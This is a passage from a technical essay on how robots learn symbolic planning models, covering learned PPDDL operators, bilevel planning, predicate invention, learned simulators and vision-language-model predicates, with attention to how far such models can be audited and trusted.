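To learn each precondition, the agent trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and converted its scores into probabilities. It modeled the effects with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every recorded end state and adds up the bumps. After splitting the effects into independent parts and merging near-duplicates, it had 30 symbols. For each skill, it then looked for combinations of symbols from which the skill could start, and wrote a rule for each combination it found.

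The result was 345 rules in PPDDL, an extension of PDDL in which an action can have several outcomes with different probabilities. PPDDL does not allow a precondition to hold with some probability, so Konidaris and colleagues added a fact, `notfailed`, that is true at the start and is a precondition of every rule. If a skill has a 20% chance of being unable to start, its rule deletes `notfailed` with probability 0.2, after which no rule can apply.

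Many of the 345 rules describe situations that never arise. For instance, every recorded state near the top of the maze came from the one open cell at that height, where a ladder begins, so the agent learned rules for climbing down from anywhere high enough, including positions inside solid concrete. Konidaris and colleagues regard these as harmless over-generalizations that experience would soon correct if the agent could get to such places, but an auditor would still have to work through them.

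Planning was fast. The times below are for mGPT, an off-the-shelf planner that computes a policy, meaning a choice of action for each state the agent may reach:

| Goal | Fewest skills needed | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Get the key | 14 | 35 ms |
| Get the treasure | 26 | 64 ms |
| Bring the treasure home | 42 | 181 ms |

The 42 skills of the last plan amount to roughly 3,800 elementary moves.

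The rules only approximate the learned probabilities, however. For each combination of symbols, the agent sampled 100 states and estimated the probability that the skill could start. It discarded rules with an estimate below 5% and rounded estimates above 95% up to 1. The rounding can only make plans look safer. In the worst case, each of the 42 steps would use a rule with an estimate just above 0.95. The probability that all 42 skills could start would then be 0.95⁴² ≈ 0.12, but the planner would treat it as 1. This is a bound on the effect of rounding, not a measured result. If the estimates were all 0.99, the product would be about 0.66. Konidaris and colleagues reported how long planning took but not how often the agent brought the treasure home.

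### A robot that moves a bottle

The robot experiment used Anathema Device, a wheeled robot with two arms and a depth camera. Its room contained a cupboard, a cooler, a green water bottle and a switch for a bright light inside the cupboard. The task was to move the bottle from one container to the other.

Anathema had ten skills: driving to either container, opening and closing each of them, turning the switch on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle. The room and the robot's body imposed constraints that nobody had written into the skills. The robot needed both grippers to open or close a container, so it couldn't do either while holding the bottle. When open, the cupboard door blocked the switch. When the light was on, its glare kept the robot from seeing the markers it used to find the bottle and the shelf.

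The data came from only 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand to cover the different situations evenly. Before and after each execution, the robot recorded its position and heading (three numbers), its arm joint angles (12 numbers) and a depth image. Software turned the images into three-dimensional grids that marked which parts of the cupboard and cooler areas were occupied, then compressed the grids to 15 numbers. This gave the low-level state 30 dimensions.

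The theory requires a complete state, but the camera could not capture everything. The researchers therefore gave the robot a simple memory, which filled hidden regions with what the camera had last captured there and treated the container the robot was not facing as unchanged.

The robot learned 12 operators from these data. Each skill had one operator, except picking up and putting down, which had separate operators for different locations. In the first test, the bottle started in the closed cooler and had to end up in the closed cupboard with the light off. In the second, the bottle had to go from the cupboard to the cooler, and the light had to be on at the end. mGPT solved the two problems in 5 and 4 milliseconds, and the robot carried out both plans.

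Both plans show foresight. In the first, Anathema starts at the cooler and opens it, but leaves the bottle inside. It drives to the cupboard, turns off the light and opens the door, then goes back for the bottle. If it had picked up the bottle first, it could not have opened the cupboard.

After each skill, the robot worked out which symbols were true, made a new plan and took the first step. To choose the true symbols, it compared the current state with the distributions for each group of variables and picked the best match. This method always picks a match, so it would classify a half-open door as either open or closed. The article illustrates one run of each plan and gives no success rate over repeated runs.

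### Reading the symbols

Here is the learned operator for closing the cupboard, without its costs:

```
(:action cupboard_close1
  :precondition (and (symbol1) (symbol3) (symbol5))
  :effect (probabilistic
    0.7647 (and (symbol4) (not (symbol5)))
    0.2353 (and (symbol4) (symbol7)
                (not (symbol5)) (not (symbol6)))))
```

Unlike the Playroom's short decision trees, the symbols for Anathema's cupboard are distributions over compressed image data. The numbers mean nothing by themselves, so nobody could audit the symbols as they stand.

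Konidaris and colleagues therefore made a picture of each symbol by drawing 200 samples from its distribution, reconstructing the robot's position, its arms or the occupied space from each sample, and averaging the results. The picture for `symbol4` shows a closed cupboard with some stray specks around the frame, and the one for `symbol5` shows an open cupboard. A symbol usually restricts only some of the variables, and they had to fill in the others with typical values, so a viewer has to know which parts of a picture come from the symbol.

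Readers also need background knowledge to interpret some of the pictures. `symbol3` shows both arms folded away. It can stand for "not holding anything" because every skill ends by folding the arms unless the robot is carrying an object, but the picture doesn't show this.

The complete model fits in a table, with names taken from these pictures. "Can't start" is the estimated probability that the skill is unavailable even though the listed conditions hold. In this experiment, such a failure leaves the state unchanged, so the robot can try again.

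| Skill | Requires | Main result | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to cooler | at cupboard | at cooler | none |
| Drive to cupboard | at cooler | at cupboard | light also goes off, 4.2% |
| Open cupboard | at cupboard, arms folded, cupboard closed | cupboard open | none |
| Close cupboard | at cupboard, arms folded, cupboard open | cupboard closed | light also goes on, 23.5% |
| Switch light on | at cupboard, cupboard closed, light off | light on | can't start, 14.1% |
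| Switch light off | at cupboard, cupboard closed, light on | light off | can't start, 23.8%; runs but changes nothing, 6.9% |
| Open cooler | at cooler, arms folded, cooler closed | cooler open | stays closed, 7.7% |
| Close cooler | at cooler, arms folded, cooler open | cooler closed | none |
| Pick up at cooler | at cooler, cooler open, bottle in cooler | holding bottle, no bottle in cooler | none |
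| Put down at cooler | at cooler, cooler open, holding bottle | bottle in cooler, arms folded | can't start, 5.5% |
| Pick up at cupboard | at cupboard, arms folded, cupboard open, light off, no bottle in cooler | holding bottle | can't start, 5.6% |
| Put down at cupboard | at cupboard, cupboard open, light off, holding bottle | arms folded | can't start, 7.0% |

### Auditing the operators

The model, learned from a small amount of data, contains all the constraints that the room and the robot's body imposed. It correctly omits "arms folded" from the two switch skills, because they use only the right arm and the robot carries the bottle in its left gripper.

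The unwanted outcomes have several causes. According to the model, driving to the cupboard turns off the light about 4% of the time. Konidaris and colleagues traced this to a single run in which image compression made the switch appear to have moved. Anyone who reads the operator can see that something is wrong, since driving across a room doesn't flip a switch.

The 24% failure rate for switching the light off is harder to recognise as an error, because robots do fumble switches and the number looks believable. Konidaris and colleagues attribute it to inaccurate learning of the skill's precondition or effects. They attribute the further cases in which the skill runs and changes nothing to another compression artefact, again in a single run.

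The robot lifts the cooler's lid with one arm and pushes it open with the other. The cooler can really stay closed after this, because in one of 13 runs the robot pushed too hard and the lid bounced shut. The resulting failure estimate of 7.7% is very rough. With one failure in 13 independent runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 0.2% to 36%.

The model gives a 23.5% chance that the light goes on when the robot closes the cupboard. This is the largest side effect in the model, but the article doesn't comment on it, though it explains the errors in driving and in the switch skills. The figure 0.2353 is 4/17 rounded, which suggests that the change appeared in four of 17 recorded runs. The robot's arm may have knocked the switch, or the cause may be perception, because the open door hides the switch until the door closes. A reader can't tell which from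 the operator alone and would have to check the recordings or watch the robot.

Other parts of the model are correct only for this particular task. The operator for picking up the bottle at the cupboard requires that no bottle be in the cooler and that the robot's arms be folded, but not that the bottle be in the cupboard. With one bottle and three possible places, those conditions are enough to establish that the bottle is in the cupboard, and Konidaris and colleagues point out that a separate symbol would be redundant. But if someone takes the bottle out of the room, the model will still predict that the robot can pick it up from the cupboard. If someone puts a second bottle in the cooler, the model will rule out picking up the first. As with the second key in the door example, a reader can notice that the model depends on the details of the task, but a plan validator can't.

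### What the plan's probability measures

The first plan has 11 steps. Suppose the robot runs them in order without retrying or replanning. Five steps are certain in the model. The two drives to the cupboard can be left out of the product, because their only side effect is to turn the light off, which this task wants anyway. That leaves four steps:

| Step | Probability of the result the plan needs | Reason for the shortfall |
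|---|---|---|
| Open cooler | 0.9231 | a real failure |
| Switch light off | 0.6930 | errors of learning and compression |
| Put bottle in cupboard | 0.9303 | doubt about whether the skill can start |
| Close cupboard with light still off | 0.7647 | unexplained |

Their product is about 0.46. (If every step must run, the figure drops to 0.44, because the robot can't switch off a light that is already off according to the model.) Konidaris and colleagues do not report this calculation, and it doesn't describe how their robot operated, because the robot replanned after every step.

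The formula combines all these sources of risk into one number, 0.46, which doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the world and how much from the model. A safety reviewer might take it to mean that the plan fails more than half the time. If the bouncing lid is the only real problem, the plan should succeed about 92% of the time, or about 71% if closing the cupboard also really turns on the light.

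In the operators, outcomes that the robot recorded after running a skill have a cost, while the "can't start" outcomes, which come from the learned classifiers, have none. A reader can therefore tell recorded outcomes from the classifiers' uncertainty, but not real events from artefacts, because the bouncing lid and the light that seems to go off during a drive both have costs.

The effect of an error also depends on the goal. Whether or not it is real, the chance that closing the cupboard turns on the light counts against the first plan but helps in the second task, where the light must be on at the end.

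### Missing symbols and better data

Besides wrong probabilities, a learned model can contain wrong effects. In *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019) applied the older, set-based procedure to skills that a simulated robot had taught itself. The robot lit bulbs by touching them. In one setting, touching bulb 1 also lit bulb 2, but the learned operator listed bulb 2 going off as an effect. The decision tree for the skill's effects tested only bulb 1, which was enough to tell successful runs from other states. The procedure assumed that the skill had erased whatever was known about bulb 2. Fitting the sets more tightly to the recorded examples corrected the error.

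In another setting, bulb 1 would light only if bulb 2 was off. None of the robot's skills could turn a bulb off, and the procedure makes symbols only from the effects of skills. The model therefore had no symbol for "bulb 2 is off" and could not represent the precondition, even with tighter sets. An auditor would have to notice that a condition was missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong one.

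An agent's experience also limits its vocabulary. In *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017), an agent chooses its next skill according to where its model is most uncertain. It keeps a probability distribution over possible models, so it can distinguish an outcome seen in 8 of 10 runs from one seen in 800 of 1,000. In the Treasure Game and a second game, agents that chose skills at random, or always chose the one they had tried least in the current situation, needed two to three times as many executions to observe the same number of possible transitions. After 200 executions in the Treasure Game, neither of these simpler agents had obtained the treasure, so neither had a reason to create a symbol for having it.

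In *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems*, the agent also finds its own skills in the Treasure Game. It starts with five elementary actions and rebuilds its PPDDL model after each cycle of exploration, partly to plan where to explore next.

Symbols based on map positions also become useless when the robot moves to another building. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019) instead defines symbols by what the agent senses around itself, such as being at a dead end. These symbols carry over to new places but are not enough for planning on their own. For example, a robot that drives inward from the end of a given corridor always reaches the same junction, but the type of junction depends on the corridor. Since all the dead ends look alike, the learned rule gives each type a probability of 0.5, even though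 the skill is deterministic. The agent therefore learns location labels for each new task and attaches them to the portable symbols. James and colleagues report that in the Treasure Game, the agent initially needed about 1,600 samples to learn an adequate model of a level, but only about 900 after four levels and 700 after seven.

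## Imperfect symbolic plans tested in a continuous simulator

Konidaris and colleagues built symbolic models that replace the low-level world during planning, so errors in the model carried over into the plan. *Bilevel planning* relies less on the symbols, using the symbolic model only to generate candidate plans. A second search fills in the details that the symbols leave out, such as exactly where to grip a key, and tests each plan in a simulator. The approach comes from task and motion planning, a branch of robotics in which engineers have mostly written the symbols by hand.

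### Two nested searches

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) describe a typical planner of this kind in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*. Besides predicates and operators, it needs a *sampler* for each operator, which proposes values for the skill's continuous parameters. It also needs a simulator, a function *f* that takes a low-level state and a fully specified action and returns the next low-level state. Silver and colleagues assume that *f* is known and deterministic. The planner works as follows:

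1. Run the predicates' classifiers on the starting state *x*₀ to get the symbolic state *s*₀.
2. Search the symbolic model for an abstract plan. The plan comes with the symbolic states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ that its operators predict.
3. For step *i*, draw parameter values from the sampler, which gives a complete action *a*ᵢ.
4. Simulate the action, *x*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ), and test whether the predicates true in *x*ᵢ are those in *s*ᵢ.
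5. If they are, move to the next step. If not, draw new values. After a fixed number of failures, go back one step and draw new values there.
6. If the goal holds after the last step, return the actions. If the search backs out of the first step, give up on this abstract plan and try the next one.

Suppose the sampler for `pick-up-key` first proposes a grip on the wrong end of the key. The simulated robot picks up the key and drives to the door, and both steps produce the predicted symbolic states. Then `unlock-door` leaves the bolt in place. The planner tries other ways of turning the key, then other places to stop at the door, and finally another grip. With a limit of 10 samples per step, one bad grip can lead to 100 simulated attempts at the lock. But the planner can recover, even though no predicate distinguishes the two ends of the key.

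Any plan this procedure returns has already reached the goal in the simulator. If the simulator, the starting state and the goal classifiers are correct, the plan works, however bad the other predicates and operators are. The guarantee covers only what the planner tests, though, so a plan that knocks over a vase on the way still passes if no predicate involves the vase.

The planner is not guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists. Silver and colleagues note that their planner can miss a solution because it never returns to an abstract plan it has given up on. They say straightforward extensions would fix this.

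### Downward refinement

A symbolic model has the *downward refinement property* if every plan that solves the symbolic problem can be turned into a real solution. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) defines the property this way and extends it to actions with several possible outcomes. A model with this property is plan-sound as long as the robot may choose the continuous parameters. A planner could then commit to the first abstract plan it found and search only for suitable parameter values.

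For a single operator, the property requires that from *every* low-level state in which the preconditions hold, the sampler can propose values that lead to the predicted symbolic state. Silver and colleagues require this from only *one* such state. An operator in their models therefore indicates that the skill can work when its preconditions hold, but not how often it does.

They chose the weaker requirement because learned symbols usually discard geometry that matters. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a robot has to press two buttons with its gripper or a stick. No predicate records whether a button is within reach, so the first abstract plan presses both buttons with the gripper and fails in the simulator. A later plan picks up the stick. Where the robot grips the stick also matters, because pressing a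 distant button requires a low grip, which the stick's holder may block.

Whether a grip is good depends on what the robot will do several steps later. Silver, Athalye and colleagues therefore don't rely on the subgoal conditions, which let a planner ignore differences between end states, such as different grips. New predicates, such as one for reachability, can reduce the problem, but the researchers consider many geometric constraints too hard to capture perfectly in symbols.

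### Inventing predicates that save planning time

If the simulator rejects bad plans, predicates are useful to the extent that they reduce testing time. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues use this criterion to invent predicates. Their robot starts with controllers, the predicates needed to state goals, and 50 to 200 demonstrations, one for each training task. In Blocks, a block-stacking environment, the given predicates are `On` and `OnTable`.

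The program builds new candidate predicates from a *grammar*, a set of rules for building complex conditions from simple ones. The simplest candidates compare one feature of an object with a number. The others add "not" and "for all". The program lists 200 candidates, simplest first, and searches for a good subset.

To evaluate a subset, the program first learns operators from the demonstrations. It groups the recorded steps by which predicates changed, and each group becomes an operator with those changes as its effects. The preconditions are the relevant predicates that were true before every step in the group. For example, if the robot unlocked the door once with the radio on and once with it off, but was at the door holding the key both times, the preconditions are `at-door` and `holding-key`.

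Measuring the actual planning time for each subset would take too long, since the samplers are neural networks that need training. The program therefore runs only the symbolic search and guesses whether each abstract plan π̂ could be refined. The guess compares its number of actions, *c*(π̂), with that of the demonstration π*:

*P*(π̂ can be refined) ≈ (1 − ε) · ε^|*c*(π̂) − *c*(π*)|, with ε = 10⁻⁵

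Silver and colleagues assume that the demonstrators were close to optimal, so they give a plan as long as the demonstration a probability of 0.99999. A two-action plan for a task that took the demonstrator six actions gets about 10⁻²⁰, because the demonstrator would probably have used the shorter plan if it worked. A much longer plan may work, but the planner would take a long time to reach it.

The program uses these probabilities to estimate the expected planning time. It counts the nodes that the symbolic search creates, then adds 1,000 units for refinement and another 100,000 if no plan works. It starts with the goal predicates and repeatedly adds the candidate predicate that lowers the estimate most, stopping when none lowers it.

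In one Blocks task, the robot has to put block 2 on block 3 and block 1 on block 2, but block 4 is on top of block 2. With only the goal predicates, the model yields a plan that stacks blocks without picking them up. The first invented predicate amounts to "holding" and rules this out. With the second, which amounts to "nothing above", plans move block 4 out of the way but still have the robot hold two blocks at once. The third, "hand empty", prevents this.

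Silver and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with 50 new tasks in each, a limit of 10 seconds per task, and 10 repetitions of the whole experiment. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Environment | Invented predicates | Handwritten predicates | Invented, first abstract plan only | Goal predicates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 39.6 |
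| Blocks | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 3.2 |
| Painting | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Tools | 96.8 | 100.0 | 42.8 | 0.0 |

The third column of figures gives the results when the planner tries to refine only the first plan, as if the model had the downward refinement property. This barely lowers the success rate in three environments. In Tools, which has physical constraints that the grammar can't express, the first plan leads to a solution in fewer than half of the tasks. A validator would accept all these plans, because they are valid in the symbolic model. Testing further plans in the simulator raises the success rate to 96.8%.

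### Reading a model built for speed

The invented predicates are short formulas, which a person can read if the features have clear meanings, but the operators that use them may still mislead the reader. In the line environment, the program invented the predicate "this block is on no target" and made it a precondition for picking up a block. The robot can physically pick up a block that is already on a target, but this was never useful in the demonstrations, and ruling it out speeds up the search. An auditor would therefore be wrong to read the precondition as a physical limit. If a new task started with a block on the wrong target, this operator couldn't move it.

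A symbolic model can also predict accurately but be less useful for planning. For comparison with their main method, Silver and colleagues tried choosing predicates by how well the operators predicted the next symbolic state. In Blocks, the goal predicates and "holding" were enough for correct predictions on the demonstrations, so the program stopped adding predicates. It consistently picked good predicates but too few, and it solved far fewer tasks than the main method.

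A designer still has to supply a suitable grammar. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) presents this requirement and the use of candidate predicates from large pretrained models as limitations in complex environments. It describes a method that instead trains neural networks as predicates, with no list of candidates. The networks can represent conditions that no short formula captures, but an auditor then has no formula to read.

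The time spent on search can also decide whether the robot finds a plan at all. In a kitchen task from *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (Bora and Ugur, 2026), a robot has to pick, chop, cook and plate each of six to eight ingredients. An earlier planner with learned operators found no plan, even without a time limit. Bora and Ugur looked for pairs of actions in which the first creates a condition that the second uses up, and combined each pair into a single operator. With these combined operators, the planner solved the kitchen task, and across four environments it ran up to about 4.6 times faster.

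### Inventing the actions as well

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues took the robot's controllers as given. In *From Reals to Logic and Back*, Shah, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived both predicates and actions from recorded movements alone.

They look at the position and orientation of one object relative to another, such as a gripper relative to a can. Some of these relative poses occur in many successful recordings although they make up a tiny part of the space. For a region ρ, the measure of interest is roughly

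criticality(ρ) = (share of solutions that pass through ρ) ÷ (volume of ρ)

Each high-value region becomes a predicate. For example, the region around the can from which the gripper can grasp it becomes the equivalent of "holding". Actions are the observed changes from one symbolic state to another. The regions also serve as samplers, because the planner can draw a pose from the target region.

To learn preconditions, Shah and colleagues also take the predicates common to all the states in which an action started. They call the result "conservative yet sound" and cite earlier work for this. The main text contains no soundness or completeness theorem for the method as a whole. The argument for the preconditions is short. Assume that actions are deterministic, that the robot observes the state fully, and that the true precondition is a list of available predicates that must all hold. Every state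 from which the action worked then contains that list. The intersection of those states therefore contains it too:

Pre(true) ⊆ *s*₁ ∩ *s*₂ ∩ … ∩ *s*ₖ = Pre(learned)

A learned operator then never applies where the real action is impossible. It may be too strict and also rule out cases where the action is possible, especially when there are few recordings, so the argument does not guarantee completeness.

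The method departs from these assumptions in two ways. First, it removes preconditions that look accidental, namely those that involve no object the action changes and that never changed in the recordings. Suppose the robot needs light to find the keyhole, and the lamp was on in every recording. The intersection includes `lamp-on`, but the pruning step deletes it, so the operator applies even in the dark. Second, nothing ensures that the invented predicates can express the true precondition. If one "holding" region includes grips on both ends of the key, no intersection can separate them.

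Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the learned abstractions can be incorrect, and leave guarantees for the action models to future work. A 2025 workshop version by Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava still lists "strong theoretical guarantees" as an aim. Their planner handles errors as other bilevel planners do, by refining each abstract plan with a motion planner and moving on to the next if this fails. It also uses the failure to look for a missing relation, adds it to the vocabulary and learns the actions again.

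The models worked well in deterministic environments. The method learned 24 predicates and 12 actions from 50 recordings with one or two planks, though about half the recordings didn't reach the goal. It then solved all test problems with 3 to 24 planks, every problem in a simulated café, and 96% of those in a packing task. A problem counted as solved if the planner found a complete sequence of low-level actions. In the café, symbolic planning took 0.17 seconds on average and refinement took 658 seconds. The final version, *From Real World to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava, 2025), reports success with up to 18 times as many objects as in training.

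The learned relations have labels such as `plank_plank_1`. Shah and colleagues say on their project page, *From the Real World to Logic and Back* (2025), that they added readable names for clarity. They worked out the meanings by looking at sampled poses, much as Konidaris and colleagues did with pictures of Anathema's symbols. For example, they read `plank_plank_0` as "not parallel", but by their own definition it means that two planks are in none of the learned relations, so it also excludes one lying on top of the other.

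### When the simulator is learned too

In the experiments of Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, the same function *f* tests the plans and then determines whether they succeed. The simulator is therefore exact, which guarantees that a plan that passes the test will succeed. A wrong symbol slows planning or, at worst, leaves the robot without a plan. A real robot has only an approximate simulator, so a wrong symbol can also make the robot's behavior unsafe.

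Suppose a learned predicate `path-clear` is true at the top of a staircase. In an exact simulator, the robot falls and doesn't reach the place the plan predicts, so the planner rejects the plan. A simulator trained on recordings from level floors may instead predict that the robot keeps driving. The plan is then valid in the symbolic model and also passes the simulator test.

In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) measured how well a learned simulator separates good plans from bad ones. They used a simulated robot arm that moves two to four blocks on a table, and trained two neural networks on 160,000 random interactions to predict how each action moves the blocks. One network must pass its information through true-or-false units, which become the symbols. The other can also use values in between, and serves as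 the simulator. Its predicted positions are off by 2.0 cm on average, compared with 3.3 cm for the first network.

The same symbolic state and action can have several outcomes, so the operators are probabilistic. The system samples 100 deterministic versions of the model, picking one outcome per operator each time, and runs an ordinary planner on each. It tests the resulting plans in the learned simulator, starting with the most frequent. A plan passes if the predicted final positions are within 7 cm of the goal. If none passes, the system searches for a plan directly in the simulator.

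Of the plans that passed, 94.2% succeeded when the robot executed them, and 90.9% of the rejected plans failed. These figures are averages over randomly generated problems of the same kind as the training data, so they don't bound the error for any particular plan.

The tolerance also rules out a guarantee. The task counts as solved only if the blocks end within 5 cm of the goal. Write *x* for the real final state, *x̂* for the predicted one and *g* for the goal. By the triangle inequality,

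‖*x* − *g*‖ ≤ ‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + ‖*x̂* − *g*‖

If predictions were never off by more than δ, a tolerance of 5 cm − δ would guarantee success. A tolerance of 7 cm can't guarantee success even with perfect predictions, but Dogangun and colleagues chose it because it sorted plans most consistently across different numbers of blocks. A stricter tolerance would also reject more plans that work.

The symbols still save a lot of time. They were enough for about 60% of the problems, which took 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for a search in the learned simulator alone. Overall success fell from 82% on problems generated with two actions to 60% on those with five, as prediction errors accumulated. When the robot could observe the real result of an action and plan again, the rates rose to 91% and 72%. The fallback search may also find a plan that works only because of an error in the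 simulator.

### Verify2Act

*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) also tests plans, but without a symbolic model. A vision-language model, which is a neural network trained on images and text, takes a camera image and generates three candidate plans, whose steps are phrases such as "pick and place red block to the left of blue block". A second network predicts the scene after each step as image features instead of pixels. A third, the critic, scores whether consecutive predictions fit together and whether the last one satisfies the goal. A person can read the plan's steps, but not the predicted states that the critic scores.

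Eze and Crick trained the predictor and the critic entirely on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workspace. The twin doesn't include the robot's arm. It moves a block to its target with some random error and lets it settle. They then tested the system on a cheap robot arm with four colored blocks, running 10 episodes of each of six tasks. All the methods they compared used the same vision-language model and the same low-level skills:

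| Method | Correct plans | Successful steps | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model alone | 93.3% | 69.2% | 53.3% |
| With a model that predicts images | 93.3% | 61.5% | 46.7% |
| With an earlier feature-based predictor | 95.0% | 73.0% | 61.7% |
| Verify2Act | 100% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

A plan counts as correct if it would reach the goal when every skill works. Verify2Act succeeded in 50 of 60 episodes, and all ten failures were slips in grasping or placing a block. The plans in those ten episodes also passed the test, which couldn't detect the slips because the digital twin has no arm that could slip.

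The vision-language model alone gave a correct plan in 56 of 60 episodes, which left the checker only four wrong plans to correct. Verify2Act succeeded in 18 more episodes but had only four more correct plans, so at least 14 of the extra successes must come from skills that failed less often. Eze and Crick credit the selection among candidate plans, and some correct plans may be easier to carry out than others. But the checker had no direct information about which grasps would slip, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in task success is due to checking. The difference in correct plans is also weak evidence, because if both methods were equally prone to error, all four wrong plans would come from the unaided model about 6% of the time.

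A separate test gives better evidence that the predictions are informative. Eze and Crick used simulation to determine which plans would work in 42 real scenes, and had the system rank the plans. It put a correct plan first in 71% of scenes when it used the camera image directly, and in 98% when it first fitted the digital twin to the image. Choosing at random would do so in about 6%.

How well the test identifies plans that will succeed depends on the predictor. With the earlier predictor, the critic failed to approve 38% of the plans within the allowed number of attempts. The system executes its best candidate anyway, whereas a safety check would have to stop the robot. The unapproved plans succeeded slightly more often (67%) than the approved ones (59%).

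The critic had more failures to prevent in a simulated task with cluttered nuts, where the vision-language model alone succeeded in only 17% of episodes. Verify2Act raised this to 58%, but 38.2% of the plans its critic accepted still failed. With the predictor that generates images, 21.1% of accepted plans failed, but each simulated run took 5.1 seconds instead of 0.08.

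## Predicates proposed and read by a vision-language model

Most of the learned predicates so far had no meaningful names, so researchers had to study pictures or sampled poses to work out what `symbol4` or `plank_plank_0` stood for. A vision-language model lets a system start from the name. Given two photographs, the model can describe a difference between them with a phrase such as "the robot is holding the cup". It can then answer whether that phrase is true of a new photograph. The system uses the phrase as the predicate's name and the model's answers as its grounding.

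*SkillWrapper*, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, presents a system that builds a complete symbolic model this way and proves several results about it. The robot starts with skills but no predicates or operators. The paper assumes that skills are deterministic, that an image shows everything relevant, and that the robot can tell whether a skill can start in its current state. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose predicates and to judge whether they hold.

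### How the system finds a missing predicate

The system first decides what the robot should try. The vision-language model writes a batch of skill sequences, and a program gives each one two scores. The *coverage* score rewards unfamiliar combinations of skills. The program keeps a table *Q* of how often each skill has directly followed each other skill, and computes

coverage = *H*(*Q*′) − *H*(*Q*)

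where *Q*′ is the table after the proposed sequence and *H* is Shannon entropy, which is highest when all pairs are equally common. The *balance* score is −|*r* − *r*\*|, where *r* is the share of steps that the current operators predict will work and *r*\* is a target share. Both successes and failures are useful, because failures reveal preconditions and successes reveal effects. The program picks a sequence that no other sequence beats on both scores, and the robot runs it.

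The program then searches all the recorded runs for a pair that the current predicates cannot tell apart. Two kinds of conflict lead it to ask for a new predicate:

- **Preconditions:** a skill succeeded in one run and failed in another, although both starting states satisfy its learned preconditions.
- **Effects:** a successful run and a failed run of the same skill show the same changes. With deterministic skills, this means that the successful run appears to have changed nothing.

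Suppose a kitchen robot picks up a piece of lettuce, and later fails to pick up another piece with a bun on top. If the only predicates are "hand empty" and "on station", the two starting states look identical. The program shows the images from both runs to the vision-language model, which might propose "top surface clear". The second kind of conflict arises when the robot first cooks a patty. No existing predicate changes, so the success looks the same as a failed attempt until the model proposes "cooked".

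The program provisionally adds each proposed predicate, relearns the operators and checks them against the recorded runs. A successful run passes the check if its starting state satisfies the preconditions of at least one operator, and a failed run passes if its starting state satisfies none. The program keeps the predicate if the share of runs that pass exceeds a threshold. It repeats this test for all predicates after each round of data collection and drops those that no longer help.

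The program learns operators from the successful runs, grouping them by their changes much as Silver and colleagues did.

*SkillWrapper* compares its system with two others that also use pretrained models. In VisualPredicator (Liang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes predicates as Python code. Pix2Pred (Athalye and colleagues, 2026) samples many candidate predicates and searches for a useful subset, as Silver and colleagues did with formulas. A person must give both systems goal predicates and training tasks. According to *SkillWrapper*, neither comes with an account of when its models support sound and complete planning.

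### Correct, sound and complete models

As before, *I* and *E* are a skill's true initiation and effect sets, and *Î* and *Ê* are the learned ones. Here, though, *E* includes only the states in which the skill ends successfully. *Î* contains the states that satisfy the preconditions of at least one of the skill's operators, and *Ê* contains the states that match the predicted outcome of at least one operator. The developers call a model *correct* if *Î* = *I* and *Ê* = *E* for every skill.

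In this work, a model is *sound* if, in every plan it accepts, each skill can start when its turn comes and leads to exactly the predicted symbolic state. This is plan-soundness plus the requirement that every intermediate prediction is right. *Complete* has the same meaning as before.

The first result is that a correct model learned by the system is sound and complete. The soundness result excludes plans that pass through an *effect-ambiguous* state, where two operators for the same skill both apply but predict different effects.

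This exception matters in practice. The learned kitchen model has several operators for picking things up, two of which look like this in simplified form:

```
(:action Pick_1
  :precondition (and (hand_empty) (top_surface_clear ?item)
                     (on_station ?item ?station))
  :effect (and (holding ?item) (not (hand_empty))
               (station_surface_empty ?station)
               (not (on_station ?item ?station))))

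(:action Pick_2
  :precondition (and (hand_empty) (top_surface_clear ?item))
  :effect (and (holding ?item) (not (hand_empty))))
```

Whenever `Pick_1` applies, `Pick_2` also applies, and `Pick_2` predicts that the item is still on the station while the robot holds it. The soundness result therefore does not cover any plan where the robot takes something off a station.

Suppose the lettuce is on the cutting board and the goal is to have chopped lettuce on the patty. The robot can cut the lettuce, pick it up and stack it on the patty. But with `Pick_2`, the model also allows a plan to pick up the lettuce, stack it on the patty and then cut it, because the lettuce is still listed as being on the board after it has been picked up. Both plans have three steps and pass a validator, but only the first works.

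The definition of a correct model also doesn't check which starting state leads to which end state. It only compares the model's set of starting states with the real set, and does the same for end states. Suppose a skill takes an empty-handed robot from room A to room C and from room B to room D, but takes a robot with a tray from A to D and from B to C. A model learned only from runs without a tray gets both sets right, so it counts as correct, but it mispredicts every run with a tray. The proof addresses this problem using the fact that each operator's preconditions and effects come from the same recorded runs, but that argument doesn't extend to situations the robot has never recorded.

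### What is known about a model after a few rounds

Nobody can check directly whether a learned model is correct, because the definition of correctness covers every possible low-level state. The developers prove two further results about models learned from data.

One result is that once the program has resolved every conflicting pair, the learned sets match the true ones at the start and end of every recorded run. This requires the vision-language model to find a phrase that separates each pair. The paper's main text also gives a weaker theorem, called "soundness", that each operator matches at least one recorded run. An operator could satisfy it after one success, whatever happened in other runs.

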